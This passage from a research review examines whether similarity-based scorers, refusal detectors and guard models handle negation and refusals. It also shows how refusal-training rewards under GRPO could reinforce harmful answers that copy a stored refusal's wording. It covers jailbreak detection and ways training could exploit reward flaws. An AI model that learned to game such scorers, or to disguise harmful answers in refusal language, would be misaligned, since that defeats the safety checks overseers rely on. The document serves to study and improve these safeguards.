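A more flexible repair for sentiment supports this reading. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, studied 11 encoders and found that a simple classifier could tell positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity was at most 0.064 higher for sentences with the same sentiment than for sentences with opposite sentiments. Moghadasi then trained a small network on 4,000 labelled sentences to transform the finished embeddings. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, this raised the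 difference from 0.029 to 0.393.

The transformed embeddings were of little use for other tasks. On three encoders, their correlation with human similarity ratings fell by 38 to 41 points, though attaching them to the original embeddings reduced the loss to between 2.4 and 12 points. Such a repair can only amplify a signal that the embeddings already contain. In the one encoder that Moghadasi checked for this, a classifier did no better at recognizing hate speech than always guessing the most common label, so there was no signal to amplify.

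*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) disagrees that a single embedding can handle negation. It argues that contrastive training never teaches a text embedding to count a concept against a match, and that subtracting the concept afterwards only dilutes it. But this argument is about matching text with images. When both items are texts, each embedding can record whether its sentence affirms or denies something, and HedgeMPNet's results suggest that training can make the cosine reflect this.

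### Comparing the repairs

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* tested both retrained encoders on the same benchmarks. ExcluIR contains queries that exclude something, such as a request for an actor's films except one the user names. The biomedical test uses statements that the researchers negated, hedged or strengthened.

| Test | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
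| NevIR (guessing gives 25) | 8.10 | 18.08 | 40.56 |
| ExcluIR (guessing gives 50) | 69.29 | 46.76 | 73.09 |
| CANNOT test pairs | 34.91 | 69.44 | 55.68 |
| Biomedical statements | 16.20 | 51.29 | 47.34 |
| 20 search datasets | 43.10 | 36.12 | 35.75 |

NegMPNet's lead on CANNOT is unsurprising because it trained on the same kind of pairs. Its results elsewhere are mixed, and it fell below chance on queries with exclusions. HedgeMPNet improved on all four negation tests without training on any of them, which suggests that varied training examples help. But the biomedical test rewards an encoder for placing hedged statements closer than negated ones, which is exactly what HedgeTriple trains encoders to do, and NegMPNet still did slightly better on it.

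Cao's method needs far less data. With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the test that combines negations with opposites, the eight encoders improved from 59.22% to 73.74% on the remaining examples. Using 1,000 examples added less than two more points. The method also raised gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which was already good at this test, from 81.78% to 87.43%. Cao didn't test the weights on NevIR, so there is no direct comparison with HedgeMPNet.

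The losses in search depend partly on when training stops. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained an encoder on NevIR's own examples until it scored 50.1%, but its score on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries, fell to 0.06 out of 1. A checkpoint chosen for doing well on both tests scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on MS MARCO.

Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, trained the same encoder on 2,114 examples covering many kinds of negation. After one pass through the data, it scored 34% on NevIR, which was most of its gain there, and 0.33 on MS MARCO. After 20 passes, it scored 40% on NevIR but only 0.03 on MS MARCO, and most of the MS MARCO decline came after the first pass.

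For refusal training, a loss in search quality may not matter much, because the developer can keep a separate scorer for the reward. But the loss is still a sign that the encoder has become worse at recognizing related content, so a reward based on that encoder might overrate a refusal that has little to do with the request.

*E-SENS* (2026) takes another approach, which requires no retraining or re-weighting. It separates the wanted and excluded parts of a search query, then lowers the scores of documents that match the excluded part. This works even with commercial embedding services that don't let developers change the encoder. A reward that subtracts the score for a stored harmful answer works similarly.

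### Would training on "not" help with refusals?

Refusals express negation in many ways. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on 15 refusal phrasings, including "I cannot assist with this type of request" and "I must refrain from supplying details". Petcu and colleagues call words such as "refuse", "deny" and "avoid" implicit negations. When they sorted NevIR's examples by type of negation, models did better on plain negations such as "not" than on implicit ones or negative prefixes and suffixes. Alshehri and colleagues also found a weaker negation signal in CLIP for "lacking a X" (0.55) than for "not a X" (0.65), where 0.5 means no signal.

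Training on one form of negation seems to help only a little with others. When Cao learned the weights from sentences with a simple "not" and applied them to SemAntoNeg, the average gain was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 14.5 when the weights were learned from 200 of SemAntoNeg's own examples. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that training an encoder on either NevIR or ExcluIR didn't improve its results on the other. A model that read the query and document together did carry its gains from one to the other.

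Anschütz and colleagues take the scorers' improvement on opposites as evidence that their models learned more than the word "not", but many of the Wikipedia pairs in CANNOT contain opposites. When they trained NegBLEURT without those pairs, its sensitivity to opposites fell from 0.38 to 0.10. This also removed most of the training data, and sensitivity to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35, so the smaller amount of data may explain some of the drop on opposites. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a scorer trained only on "not" to learn about opposites.

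Some evidence suggests that other forms of negation make better training material. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained language models to predict whether the next sentence in a Wikipedia article contains a negation. RoBERTa's accuracy on questions about negated passages rose from 54.1% to 65.2% when the training negations were single words such as "not", and to 68.0% when they were words such as "unable" and "careless". However, similar training on affirmative sentences alone raised accuracy to 63.9%, so most of the gain may have had nothing to do with negation.

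Indirect refusals, such as the clinic's confidentiality notice, are even harder to score correctly. Making a scorer more sensitive to "not" should lower the score of the compliant answer "I can give you the home address", but it doesn't raise the notice's score. Whether the notice then scores higher than the compliant answer depends on how much the compliant answer's score drops.

The repair could even lower the notice's score. In CANNOT's negated pairs, one sentence usually affirms what the other denies, so a scorer could learn to penalize any mismatch in negation words, a shortcut that NLI models are suspected of using. The hedges in HedgeTriple that contain "not" should weaken this shortcut, but its hedged sentences, unlike the notice, still closely restate their anchors.

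The original evaluations of the three repairs did not include refusals, although researchers have since applied NegBLEURT to model responses. Cao's method would be the easiest to adapt. A developer could learn the weights from a few hundred examples in which T is a stored refusal, P is a refusal in different words and N is a compliant answer that copies T's wording. If the weights then failed on new refusals, a classifier trained on the same embeddings could show whether the embeddings contain any usable signal of withholding.

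## Tests on real refusals and harmful answers

Chatbot responses are longer and more varied than the single sentences in most negation tests. Two studies from 2025 come closest to showing how similarity scorers treat such responses, but neither tested whether a harmful answer scores higher when it copies the wording of a stored refusal. That test would also need a reliable way to tell refusals from compliant answers. Refusal detectors, guard models and language-model judges all make mistakes in telling them apart, and some of these mistakes are the opposite of negation blindness.

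### Cosine and NegBLEURT on jailbreak responses

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks are often fragile, so a small change to the prompt can make the model refuse again. In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) tried to use this fragility to detect successful jailbreaks. They collected 161 harmful prompts and checked by hand which ones worked. They then inserted, replaced or reordered words in 1% to 25% of each prompt and sampled ten responses to every altered version. If a jailbreak is fragile, some of the ten responses should be refusals and others harmful answers. If the model always refuses, the responses should be more alike.

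To measure how alike they were, Sleem and colleagues calculated each response's average similarity to the other nine and kept the highest of the ten averages:

μ = maxᵢ (1/9) Σⱼ S(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), with j ≠ i

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are two of the responses and S is the similarity score. S was either the cosine between sentence embeddings or the score from NegBLEURT, which Anschütz and colleagues had trained on negated sentences. With cosine, the typical ranges for successful and failed jailbreaks overlapped heavily. NegBLEURT separated them much better, but the ranges still overlapped when the alterations affected about 20% of the prompt.

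We would expect this result if cosine similarity were negation-blind, but there are other possible explanations. The study measured consistency among responses and didn't match refusals and harmful answers for vocabulary. Shared subject matter could have kept the cosines high even without shared wording.

Averaging also hides differences. Suppose seven of the ten responses are refusals and three are harmful answers. If a scorer gives 0.9 to two responses of the same kind and 0.7 to a refusal paired with a harmful answer, μ is 0.83. If all ten were refusals, μ would be 0.9. Averaging reduces a difference of 0.2 between individual scores to 0.07, which ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide.

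Sleem and colleagues next built a jailbreak detector, which is more relevant to rewards because it compares responses with about 50 stored refusals. It combines the response's embedding, the cosine between that embedding and the centre of the refusals' embeddings, and the response's NegBLEURT score against each refusal. An outlier detection algorithm then flags responses that look unlike refusals.

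Without the NegBLEURT scores, the detector caught 71% of successful jailbreaks for Llama-2-7B, down from 88%, and 65% for Gemma-2-9B, down from 82%. Removing the embeddings instead raised the share caught from 88% to 92% for Llama and from 82% to 89% for Gemma, but also caused more false alarms. NegBLEURT therefore seems to have given the detector information about refusals that it could not get from the embeddings and cosine alone.

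These results apply to short extracts, not whole responses. Before scoring a response, the detector uses an NLI model to pick the sentence that most resembles a refusal or an apology. For Llama-2-7B, removing this step lowered the share of flagged responses that really were jailbreaks from 86% to 59%. But the step could also cause errors. If a response apologizes and then discloses an address, the detector might score only the apology.

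### Similarity to a harmful answer

In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the other comparison a reward could make, against a harmful answer that the model should withhold. For each harmful prompt, they used one harmful answer as the reference and collected twelve other responses. Four were also harmful answers. The rest were a one-sentence refusal, a warning against the act, a safer suggestion, three off-topic answers, a repetition of the prompt, and a promise such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it.

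A good scorer should rate all four harmful answers above each of the other responses. The table shows how often four methods did so. A tie with an off-topic answer or a repeated prompt counts as half a success. StrongReject prompts a language model to check for a refusal and then rate how specific and convincing the response is. It doesn't use the reference.

| Method | Above the refusal | Above the warning | Above the off-topic answers | Above the repeated prompt |
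|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT similarity | 66.4% | 40.5% | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Cosine similarity | 87.6% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 56.9% |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 100% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 94.5% |
| StrongReject | 94.5% | 93.8% | 86.4% | 96.5% |

The test is strict because a single low-scoring harmful answer causes a failure. Random scores would put all four harmful answers above the refusal only 20% of the time. The chance is also 20% for the warning and for the repeated prompt.

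BERT similarity, which compares embeddings, almost always identified off-topic answers. It did far worse when a harmless response discussed the request. For about a third of the prompts, at least one harmful answer scored no higher than the refusal. Repeating the prompt, which gives no help, nearly always scored at least as high as one of the harmful answers. This is good evidence that embedding similarity can depend more on a response's subject than on what the response provides, but it isn't specifically about negation, because neither a warning nor a repeated prompt needs to contain a "not".

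ROUGE-1 recall, the fraction of the reference's words that also appear in the response, did surprisingly well. Length probably explains part of this. A 12-word refusal can contain at most 6% of the words in a 200-word reference, however closely it restates the request. A long refusal that explains its reasons could score much higher, so the result may not hold for models that write such refusals.

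Language-model judges recognized refusals well but overrated empty promises. StrongReject rated all four harmful answers above the empty promise only 63.2% of the time. Another judge, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, gave empty promises an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions were to treat them as safe. Yang and colleagues improved on both by training a small judge on 300 examples, most of them selected and labelled with ROUGE-1 scores. It succeeded on 96.7% of the empty promises.

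### How well refusal detectors agree with people

Researchers often identify refusals using a list of phrases such as "I cannot". In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) checked their list against human labels for responses about cyber defence. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a similar check on responses from 32 models in a study of biosecurity risks. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them.

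| Responses | Detector | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 on cyber defence | Phrase list | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| 200 in the biosecurity study | Phrase list | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| 200 in the biosecurity study | Trained judge (SORRY-Bench) | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 401 to XSTest prompts | Phrase list | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| 401 to XSTest prompts | Guard model (WildGuard) | 96.3% | 0.93 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

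κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The phrase list for cyber defence labelled 50% of the responses as refusals, while people labelled 35%. Two unrelated sets of labels with those rates would agree on half the responses by chance. The observed agreement was 80%, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The list disagreed with people on 40 responses and counted 30 more refusals than they did, so it must have wrongly flagged 35 responses and missed 5 refusals. It included warnings about possible misuse, which helpful security advice can also contain. In the biosecurity study, by contrast, the phrase list missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones, and wrongly flagged only about four responses. In a smaller check of 50 responses in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a phrase list caught only 36% of refusals, while a guard model caught 84%.

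Models refuse in different ways, so it is hard to write one list of refusal phrases that works for all of them. Across the models Li and colleagues compared, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while 92% of GPT-4o's gave none. These differences are also a problem for similarity rewards, because a stored refusal may resemble one model's style much more than another's.

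Partial refusals are hard even for the better detectors. The XSTest figures in the table leave out 49 responses on which the human annotators disagreed. With those included, WildGuard's agreement with the majority fell from 96.3% to 89.5%. In one disputed response, the model said it couldn't give specific pest control advice and then offered general information about bed bugs. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 92% accuracy for a detector that combines keywords with a language model, but only 48.57% agreement on partial refusals. A detector that labelled every response a full refusal would have been 86% accurate, because that was the share of full refusals in the test responses.

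Checking whether a response provides the harmful content may work better than looking for a refusal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods that do this. JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each one, agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 responses. StrongReject agreed with them on 89.5%, and HarmBench, a trained classifier, on 88.3%.

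Mu also used 330 responses that contained no explicit refusal. People had labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. JADES was right on 95.2% of the 330. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks. The comparison may favour JADES somewhat, because its developers also created the set of 400 responses.

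The best detector also depends on what an application is supposed to refuse. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes safety tests of two chatbots for Singapore's government technology agency. A customer service chatbot, for example, might be expected to decline all questions about self-harm. If it gave a safe and kind answer instead, a general safety classifier would miss the failure to refuse. Goh, Khoo and colleagues found language-model judges the most effective at detecting refusals, and they recommend checking any detector against human labels before relying on it.

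### Giving refusal wording too much weight

Negation-blind scorers give too little weight to the words that mark a refusal. Guard models, which are trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, can rely on those words too heavily and label a text harmless because it contains them.

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traced this error to the guards' training data. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, another dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". The labels may well be correct, since most refusals are harmless. But a guard trained on no examples of harmful responses with refusal language can learn to treat that language as proof of safety.

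Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards by finding the internal components most responsible for the error and switching them off. On their main test, the mean failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The guards recognized harmful responses about as well as before, with the average F1 score going from 75.26% to 74.96%, and they still recognized genuine refusals.

More varied training data may prevent the error. Two other guards, trained on data from the Aegis2 collection, had much lower failure rates without any repair. Aegis2's developers added 5,200 safe responses that explain harms, suggest alternatives or change the subject, so its safe responses are less uniform. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the added responses lowered the failure rates.

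Language-model judges can have the same weakness. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges which of two responses was safer when the only difference was an apology that didn't affect safety, so the right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, and the related Command R Plus was almost neutral. In a more realistic comparison of two different models' responses, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones.

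Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less affected by such wording. If most safe responses in a test contain an apology, a judge can get a high score by detecting apologies. The agreement figures for refusal detectors have the same limitation.

Combining a similarity score with a guard model wouldn't necessarily cancel out their opposite errors. If a harmful answer contained much of a stored refusal's wording, the similarity score could be high, and the guard could label the answer safe because it sounds like a refusal.

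### Matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models

None of these studies controlled for wording by pairing harmful texts with similar safe ones. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) did so for statements. Some pairs differ mainly by a "not", while others express opposed views in different words, such as a claim that women are too emotional to lead and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In the set built from negations, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so the word alone hardly helps to distinguish harmful statements from safe ones.

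The researchers added "Yes" or "No" to each statement and extracted embeddings from every layer of 16 language models. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to give each embedding a score between 0 and 1. The training used no labels for truth or harm. It only required the scores for "Yes" and "No" to add up to about 1 and one of them to be close to 0.

Let s₊ and s₋ be the scores for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ the scores for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

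CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

The index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If each pair of scores adds up to 1, the index is 0.20 when s₊ is 0.92 and h₊ is 0.14, and 0.77 when s₊ is 0.85 and h₊ is 0.88.

A related measure, polar consistency, checks whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other:

PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋)

It is close to 0 when the scores match as they should, and negative when the preferred statement changes between "Yes" and "No".

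As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average. Switching between the negation set and the mixed set, which also contains reworded pairs, changed it by only 0.07. The probe was therefore responding to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word.

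The probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of the large models' layers, but in only 1.6% of the small models' layers. But neither measure shows which statement the probe accepts. The index would also be about 0.20 if the probe accepted the harmful statement and rejected the safe one.

These results agree with the earlier finding that embeddings can encode a negation even when it has little effect on cosine similarity. But they come from a trained probe rather than a similarity score, and from statements of opinion rather than responses to requests. A model that distinguishes a stereotype from its denial may still fail to distinguish a response that withholds an address from one that gives it.

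### A two-by-two test of refusal and wording

A direct test would compare two kinds of refusal and two kinds of compliant answer to the same request, with one of each sharing the stored refusal's wording. In the table below, the stored refusal is "I cannot give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber". The first column of scores comes from the toy model that counts shared words. The other two columns are invented to show different possible outcomes.

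| Response | Counts shared words | Recognizes refusals | Recognizes only "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: "I cannot share the home address of the patient Anna Weber." | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| *b*: "Sorry, but medical records are confidential." | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| *c*: "I can give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber: 14 Mill Lane." | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| *d*: "She lives at 14 Mill Lane." | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

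Writing *a* to *d* for the four scores, one can calculate how much the scorer responds to refusing and how much it responds to wording:

Effect of refusing = ½[(a − c) + (b − d)]

Effect of wording = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]

The effect of refusing minus the effect of wording equals b − c, so comparing the reworded refusal with the compliant answer that copies the reference shows which effect is larger.

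If *c* regularly scored above *b*, the worry about similarity rewards would be justified. The difference between *a* and *c* would then help identify the cause. That difference is only 0.05 in the column for counting shared words, so that scorer is negation-blind. It is 0.40 in the last column, so that scorer handles "cannot" well but misses the indirect refusal, and training it on more negated sentences might not help.

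If *b* scored above *c* for nearly every prompt, as in the middle column, the worry would be unfounded for that scorer and reference. Researchers should report how often *b* scores above *c* as well as the average scores, because a scorer could do well on average and still reward the wrong response for a quarter of the prompts.

The four responses should have similar lengths, since length alone can change the scores. People should label them by what they withhold, because a phrase list would miss many type *b* responses. Some compliant answers should contain a negation, as in "There is no reason to hide it: 14 Mill Lane", so that a scorer can't succeed just by detecting negation words. Researchers should also count how often models write type *c* responses during training.

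No published study appears to have run this test with a stored refusal as the reference. The responses that Yang and colleagues collected would be a good starting point because they include refusals and harmful answers to the same prompts. A researcher could store one refusal per prompt as the reference, then write new refusals, some worded like the reference and some worded differently. The harmful answers would also need editing, since Yang and colleagues did not word them to resemble a refusal.

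## Training runs that use similarity to a reference as the reward

Most recent training runs with similarity rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Whether GRPO reinforces or discourages a harmful answer with a high score therefore depends on the scores of the other responses in the group.

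### How GRPO uses the scores

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses from the model, often four to eight, and gives each one a reward. It then calculates an advantage for each response:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits how far the probabilities can move in one step and penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point.

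Suppose the clinic's model writes four responses to the request for Anna Weber's address, and the reward is each response's cosine similarity to the stored refusal. The cosines in this table are invented.

| Response | Cosine | Difference from the mean (0.76) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the reference's wording | 0.93 | +0.17 | +1.06 |
| Harmful answer in similar wording | 0.91 | +0.15 | +0.93 |
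| Short refusal | 0.62 | −0.14 | −0.87 |
| Safe redirection to the records office | 0.58 | −0.18 | −1.12 |

Training on this group reinforces the harmful answer almost as strongly as the refusal it resembles, and discourages two acceptable responses, the short refusal and the redirection. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so these errors make each other worse. The low scores of the two acceptable responses pull down the mean, which raises the harmful answer's advantage.

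GRPO can learn from a very small difference in score between a refusal and a harmful answer, as long as the refusal reliably scores higher. If the model had written only the first two responses, the mean would be 0.92 and the standard deviation 0.01, giving advantages of +1 and −1. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same advantages.

It can also amplify meaningless differences. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which trains models to forget chosen facts, rounds a refusal classifier's scores to two decimals so that tiny fluctuations don't become advantages. Rounding to two decimals wouldn't affect the clinic example, but rounding to one would make it worse, because the refusal and the harmful answer would tie at 0.9 and both get an advantage of +1.

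If the other three responses were refusals with cosines of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, the harmful answer, at 0.91, would have an advantage of −1.52. But the reward would favor the harmful answer over an acceptable refusal if the refusal's wording or length pushed its cosine below 0.91.

In principle, the damage could be temporary. As training removes the two lower-scoring refusals, the average score rises until it exceeds the harmful answer's score. If the two responses in the reference's wording stay equally common, the average reaches that point once the other refusals make up less than about 3% of what the model writes. By then, almost half of its responses would be harmful answers. The correction would also depend on a gap of 0.02, and ordinary variation in wording could easily change scores by that much.

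### A threshold for Tibetan translations

GRPO cancels any rescaling that applies equally to every score. A threshold does have an effect, because it treats scores on either side of it differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* uses one to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Tibetan–Chinese translation and Tibetan headlines. If s is the cosine between the output and the reference, and τ is the threshold, the similarity reward is

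R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and R = (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold is roughly the similarity the model had reached after a short round of imitation training on 5,000 examples. Outputs at or below the threshold get no reward, so training mainly improves adequate outputs, and differences between poor ones have no effect.

A threshold would help the clinic only if it were set at the right value. With τ at 0.60, the four advantages are +1.06, +0.93, −0.93 and −1.06, almost the same as before. With τ at 0.92, only the refusal in the reference's wording gets a reward. Its advantage is +1.73, while the harmful answer, the short refusal and the redirection each get −0.58, so all three are discouraged equally. In Frias's audit, harmful and faithful rewrites had overlapping scores, which gives little reason to expect one threshold to work across many prompts.

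The reward worked for translation. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.395 after the short imitation training to 0.452 after training with the reward. The cosine similarity with the references rose from 0.56 to 0.72, but this is weaker evidence because the reward was based on a similar measure.

The cosine-trained model had mixed results against a model trained by imitation on all the data. A language-model judge preferred the imitation model's translations in 59.2% of comparisons and the cosine-trained model's in 33.5%. For headlines, where many answers can be good, it preferred the cosine-trained model's by 51.2% to 35.1%. After translation training, the cosine-trained model also scored higher on a Chinese reading test, averaging 47.0 against 41.8.

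In the translation run, the scorer could also give a high cosine similarity to output that mixed Tibetan and Chinese, because its encoder handles both languages. The researchers added a separate reward for output that stayed in one language, using a simple rule that checked the characters. Training with BLEU and cosine rewards gave a final similarity of 0.23 without this check and 0.62 with it.

Negation blindness could create a similar flaw in a reward that trains refusals. The model might learn to exploit it in the same way during training, but a simple rule about characters couldn't fix it.

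### An adjusted cosine for explanations

*Shaping Explanations* describes a model trained to explain its answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. If g is the embedding of the model's explanation, t that of a tutor's explanation and m the average embedding of a random sample of texts from the dataset, the similarity reward is

R = 4 × [cos(g, t) − cos(g, m)]

The subtracted term differs between responses, so it doesn't cancel in GRPO as a fixed baseline would. It removes credit for sounding like explanations in general. The factor of 4 would cancel if similarity were the only reward, but here it sets how much similarity counts relative to three other rewards, which are for a correct final answer, the required format and a written reasoning step.

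Three language models then compared explanations in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. The version trained with the cosine reward reached 1554, against 1507 for a version that used ROUGE-L word overlap instead and 1467 for the baseline. Its 87-point lead over the baseline corresponds to an expected win rate of about 62%.

The exact-match reward gave one point for the correct option, so the cosine reward didn't have to measure whether the answers were right. Versions trained with cosine, word overlap or a language-model judge all reached about 58% accuracy on a reasoning test, so the choice among them affected the explanations much more than the answers. A refusal reward could similarly use a separate check for disclosure and a similarity score for tone.

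Copying the adjustment itself could backfire. If a developer averaged the embeddings of stored refusals on many topics, the topics would largely cancel out, leaving mostly what refusals have in common. Subtracting similarity to that average would then remove the reward for refusing while still rewarding a mention of Anna Weber's address.

Suppose the cosine with the average refusal is 0.80 for the refusal in the reference's wording and 0.70 for the harmful answer. Their adjusted scores, before the factor of 4, are 0.13 and 0.21, so the harmful answer now ranks first. Averaging compliant answers instead should avoid this problem.

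### PrefBERT and BLEUBERI

Two studies tested reference-based rewards on a much wider range of requests. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards for long answers to questions and instructions. They trained two models that already followed instructions, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

One reward was their own scorer, PrefBERT. Like most NLI models, it takes two texts as a single input, in this case the reference and the response. It was trained on about 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, and it outputs a predicted rating rescaled to 0 to 1. Another reward came from a larger reward model, which was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and uses no reference.

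GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and people rated a smaller sample from the 3-billion-parameter models.

| Reward used in training | 3B model, GPT-4 | 1.5B model, GPT-4 | 3B model, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.36 |
| Larger reward model | 3.99 | 3.79 | 2.55 |

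Training with BERTScore as the reward clearly made the smaller model worse, according to GPT-4's ratings. The larger model declined slightly in GPT-4's ratings and stayed almost the same in people's. Its answers were about as long as the original model's, so GPT-4's known bias toward long answers probably doesn't explain the difference. That bias does help explain the last row, where the model averaged 710 words per answer and people disliked the result.

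The 3-billion-parameter model's BERTScore rose by about 0.25 during training, so it did learn to earn more reward. But its answers tended to be generic. For example, when asked to sort some AI technologies into categories, models trained on BERTScore or ROUGE-L often just defined each one. Li and colleagues suspect that the two scores changed too little to give a strong signal. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so a narrow range alone wouldn't explain the generic answers. A better explanation would be that the scores ranked answers in a way that had little to do with quality.

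In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about an even simpler reward. They used BLEU, which counts the runs of one to four words that a response shares with the reference and penalizes responses that are too short. From a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, they chose the 5,000 on which the models' first attempts scored lowest on BLEU.

The table shows average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks.

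| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random rewards serve as a control because some models improve at mathematics even when the reward is meaningless. Here they helped little or made performance worse, so the gains came from what BLEU measured. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models, one annotator judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as that of the model trained with a reward model in 67.5% of cases, and another did so in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues also report comparable results with BERTScore as the reward.

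The references differed in quality, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the poor BERTScore results from Li and colleagues. Imitating the references lowered their 3-billion-parameter model's score from 3.59 to 2.59, which suggests that many of the references were worse than what the model could already write. Some were casual answers from Reddit. In the BLEU study, imitating the references improved all three models, but those models also had more room to improve because they had little or no training in following instructions.

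Chang and colleagues measured how the choice of reference affects BLEU on 889 prompts for which users had chosen between two chatbot answers. BLEU matched the users' choices more than 72% of the time when a strong model wrote the reference, and 60.9% of the time when a very small model did. Always choosing the longer answer matched 65.1% of the time. Using five references raised BLEU's agreement to 74.2%, close to the 76.7% and 77.6% of two reward models.

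Agreement also fell when the reference and the responses differed greatly in length. A clinic would have this problem if it stored a one-line refusal as the reference and its model wrote long, reasoned ones. Storing several refusals of different lengths and styles might reduce the problem.

### How ordinary instructions can hide polarity errors

BLEU doesn't represent meaning, so its success as a reward can't come from understanding negation. The clinic's compliant answer, scored only up to the colon, has a BLEU score of 0.83 against the stored refusal, while the confidentiality notice scores about 0. BLEU did well as a reward on four benchmarks despite this fault, which suggests that those benchmarks seldom exposed it.

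One likely reason is that responses to an ordinary instruction mostly serve the same purpose. Sampled cover letters, for example, differ in detail, structure and length, but one seldom reverses another's meaning in the same words. A scorer's treatment of "not" therefore has little effect on the ranking. But on a harmful request, some responses may refuse while others comply, and the ranking has to reflect that difference.

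Good references also make shared wording a better guide to quality. Chang and colleagues give the example of a question about the world's population in 2000, where the reference and the response with the higher BLEU score both have the correct figure of 6.1 billion. Correct answers to factual questions often depend on distinctive words and numbers, so a response that repeats them from the reference is usually right. But whether a response refuses can depend on a single common word, or on no particular word.

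BLEU's weaknesses fit this explanation. It agreed least with reward models on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same correct result can take many forms. The same refusal can also be worded in many ways.

The test of agreement with users also left out some of the most relevant cases. Some reference models had refused a few of the prompts, so Chang and colleagues kept only the prompts that every model had answered. This was sensible for a study of helpfulness, but it removed prompts where refusing and complying were both realistic options.

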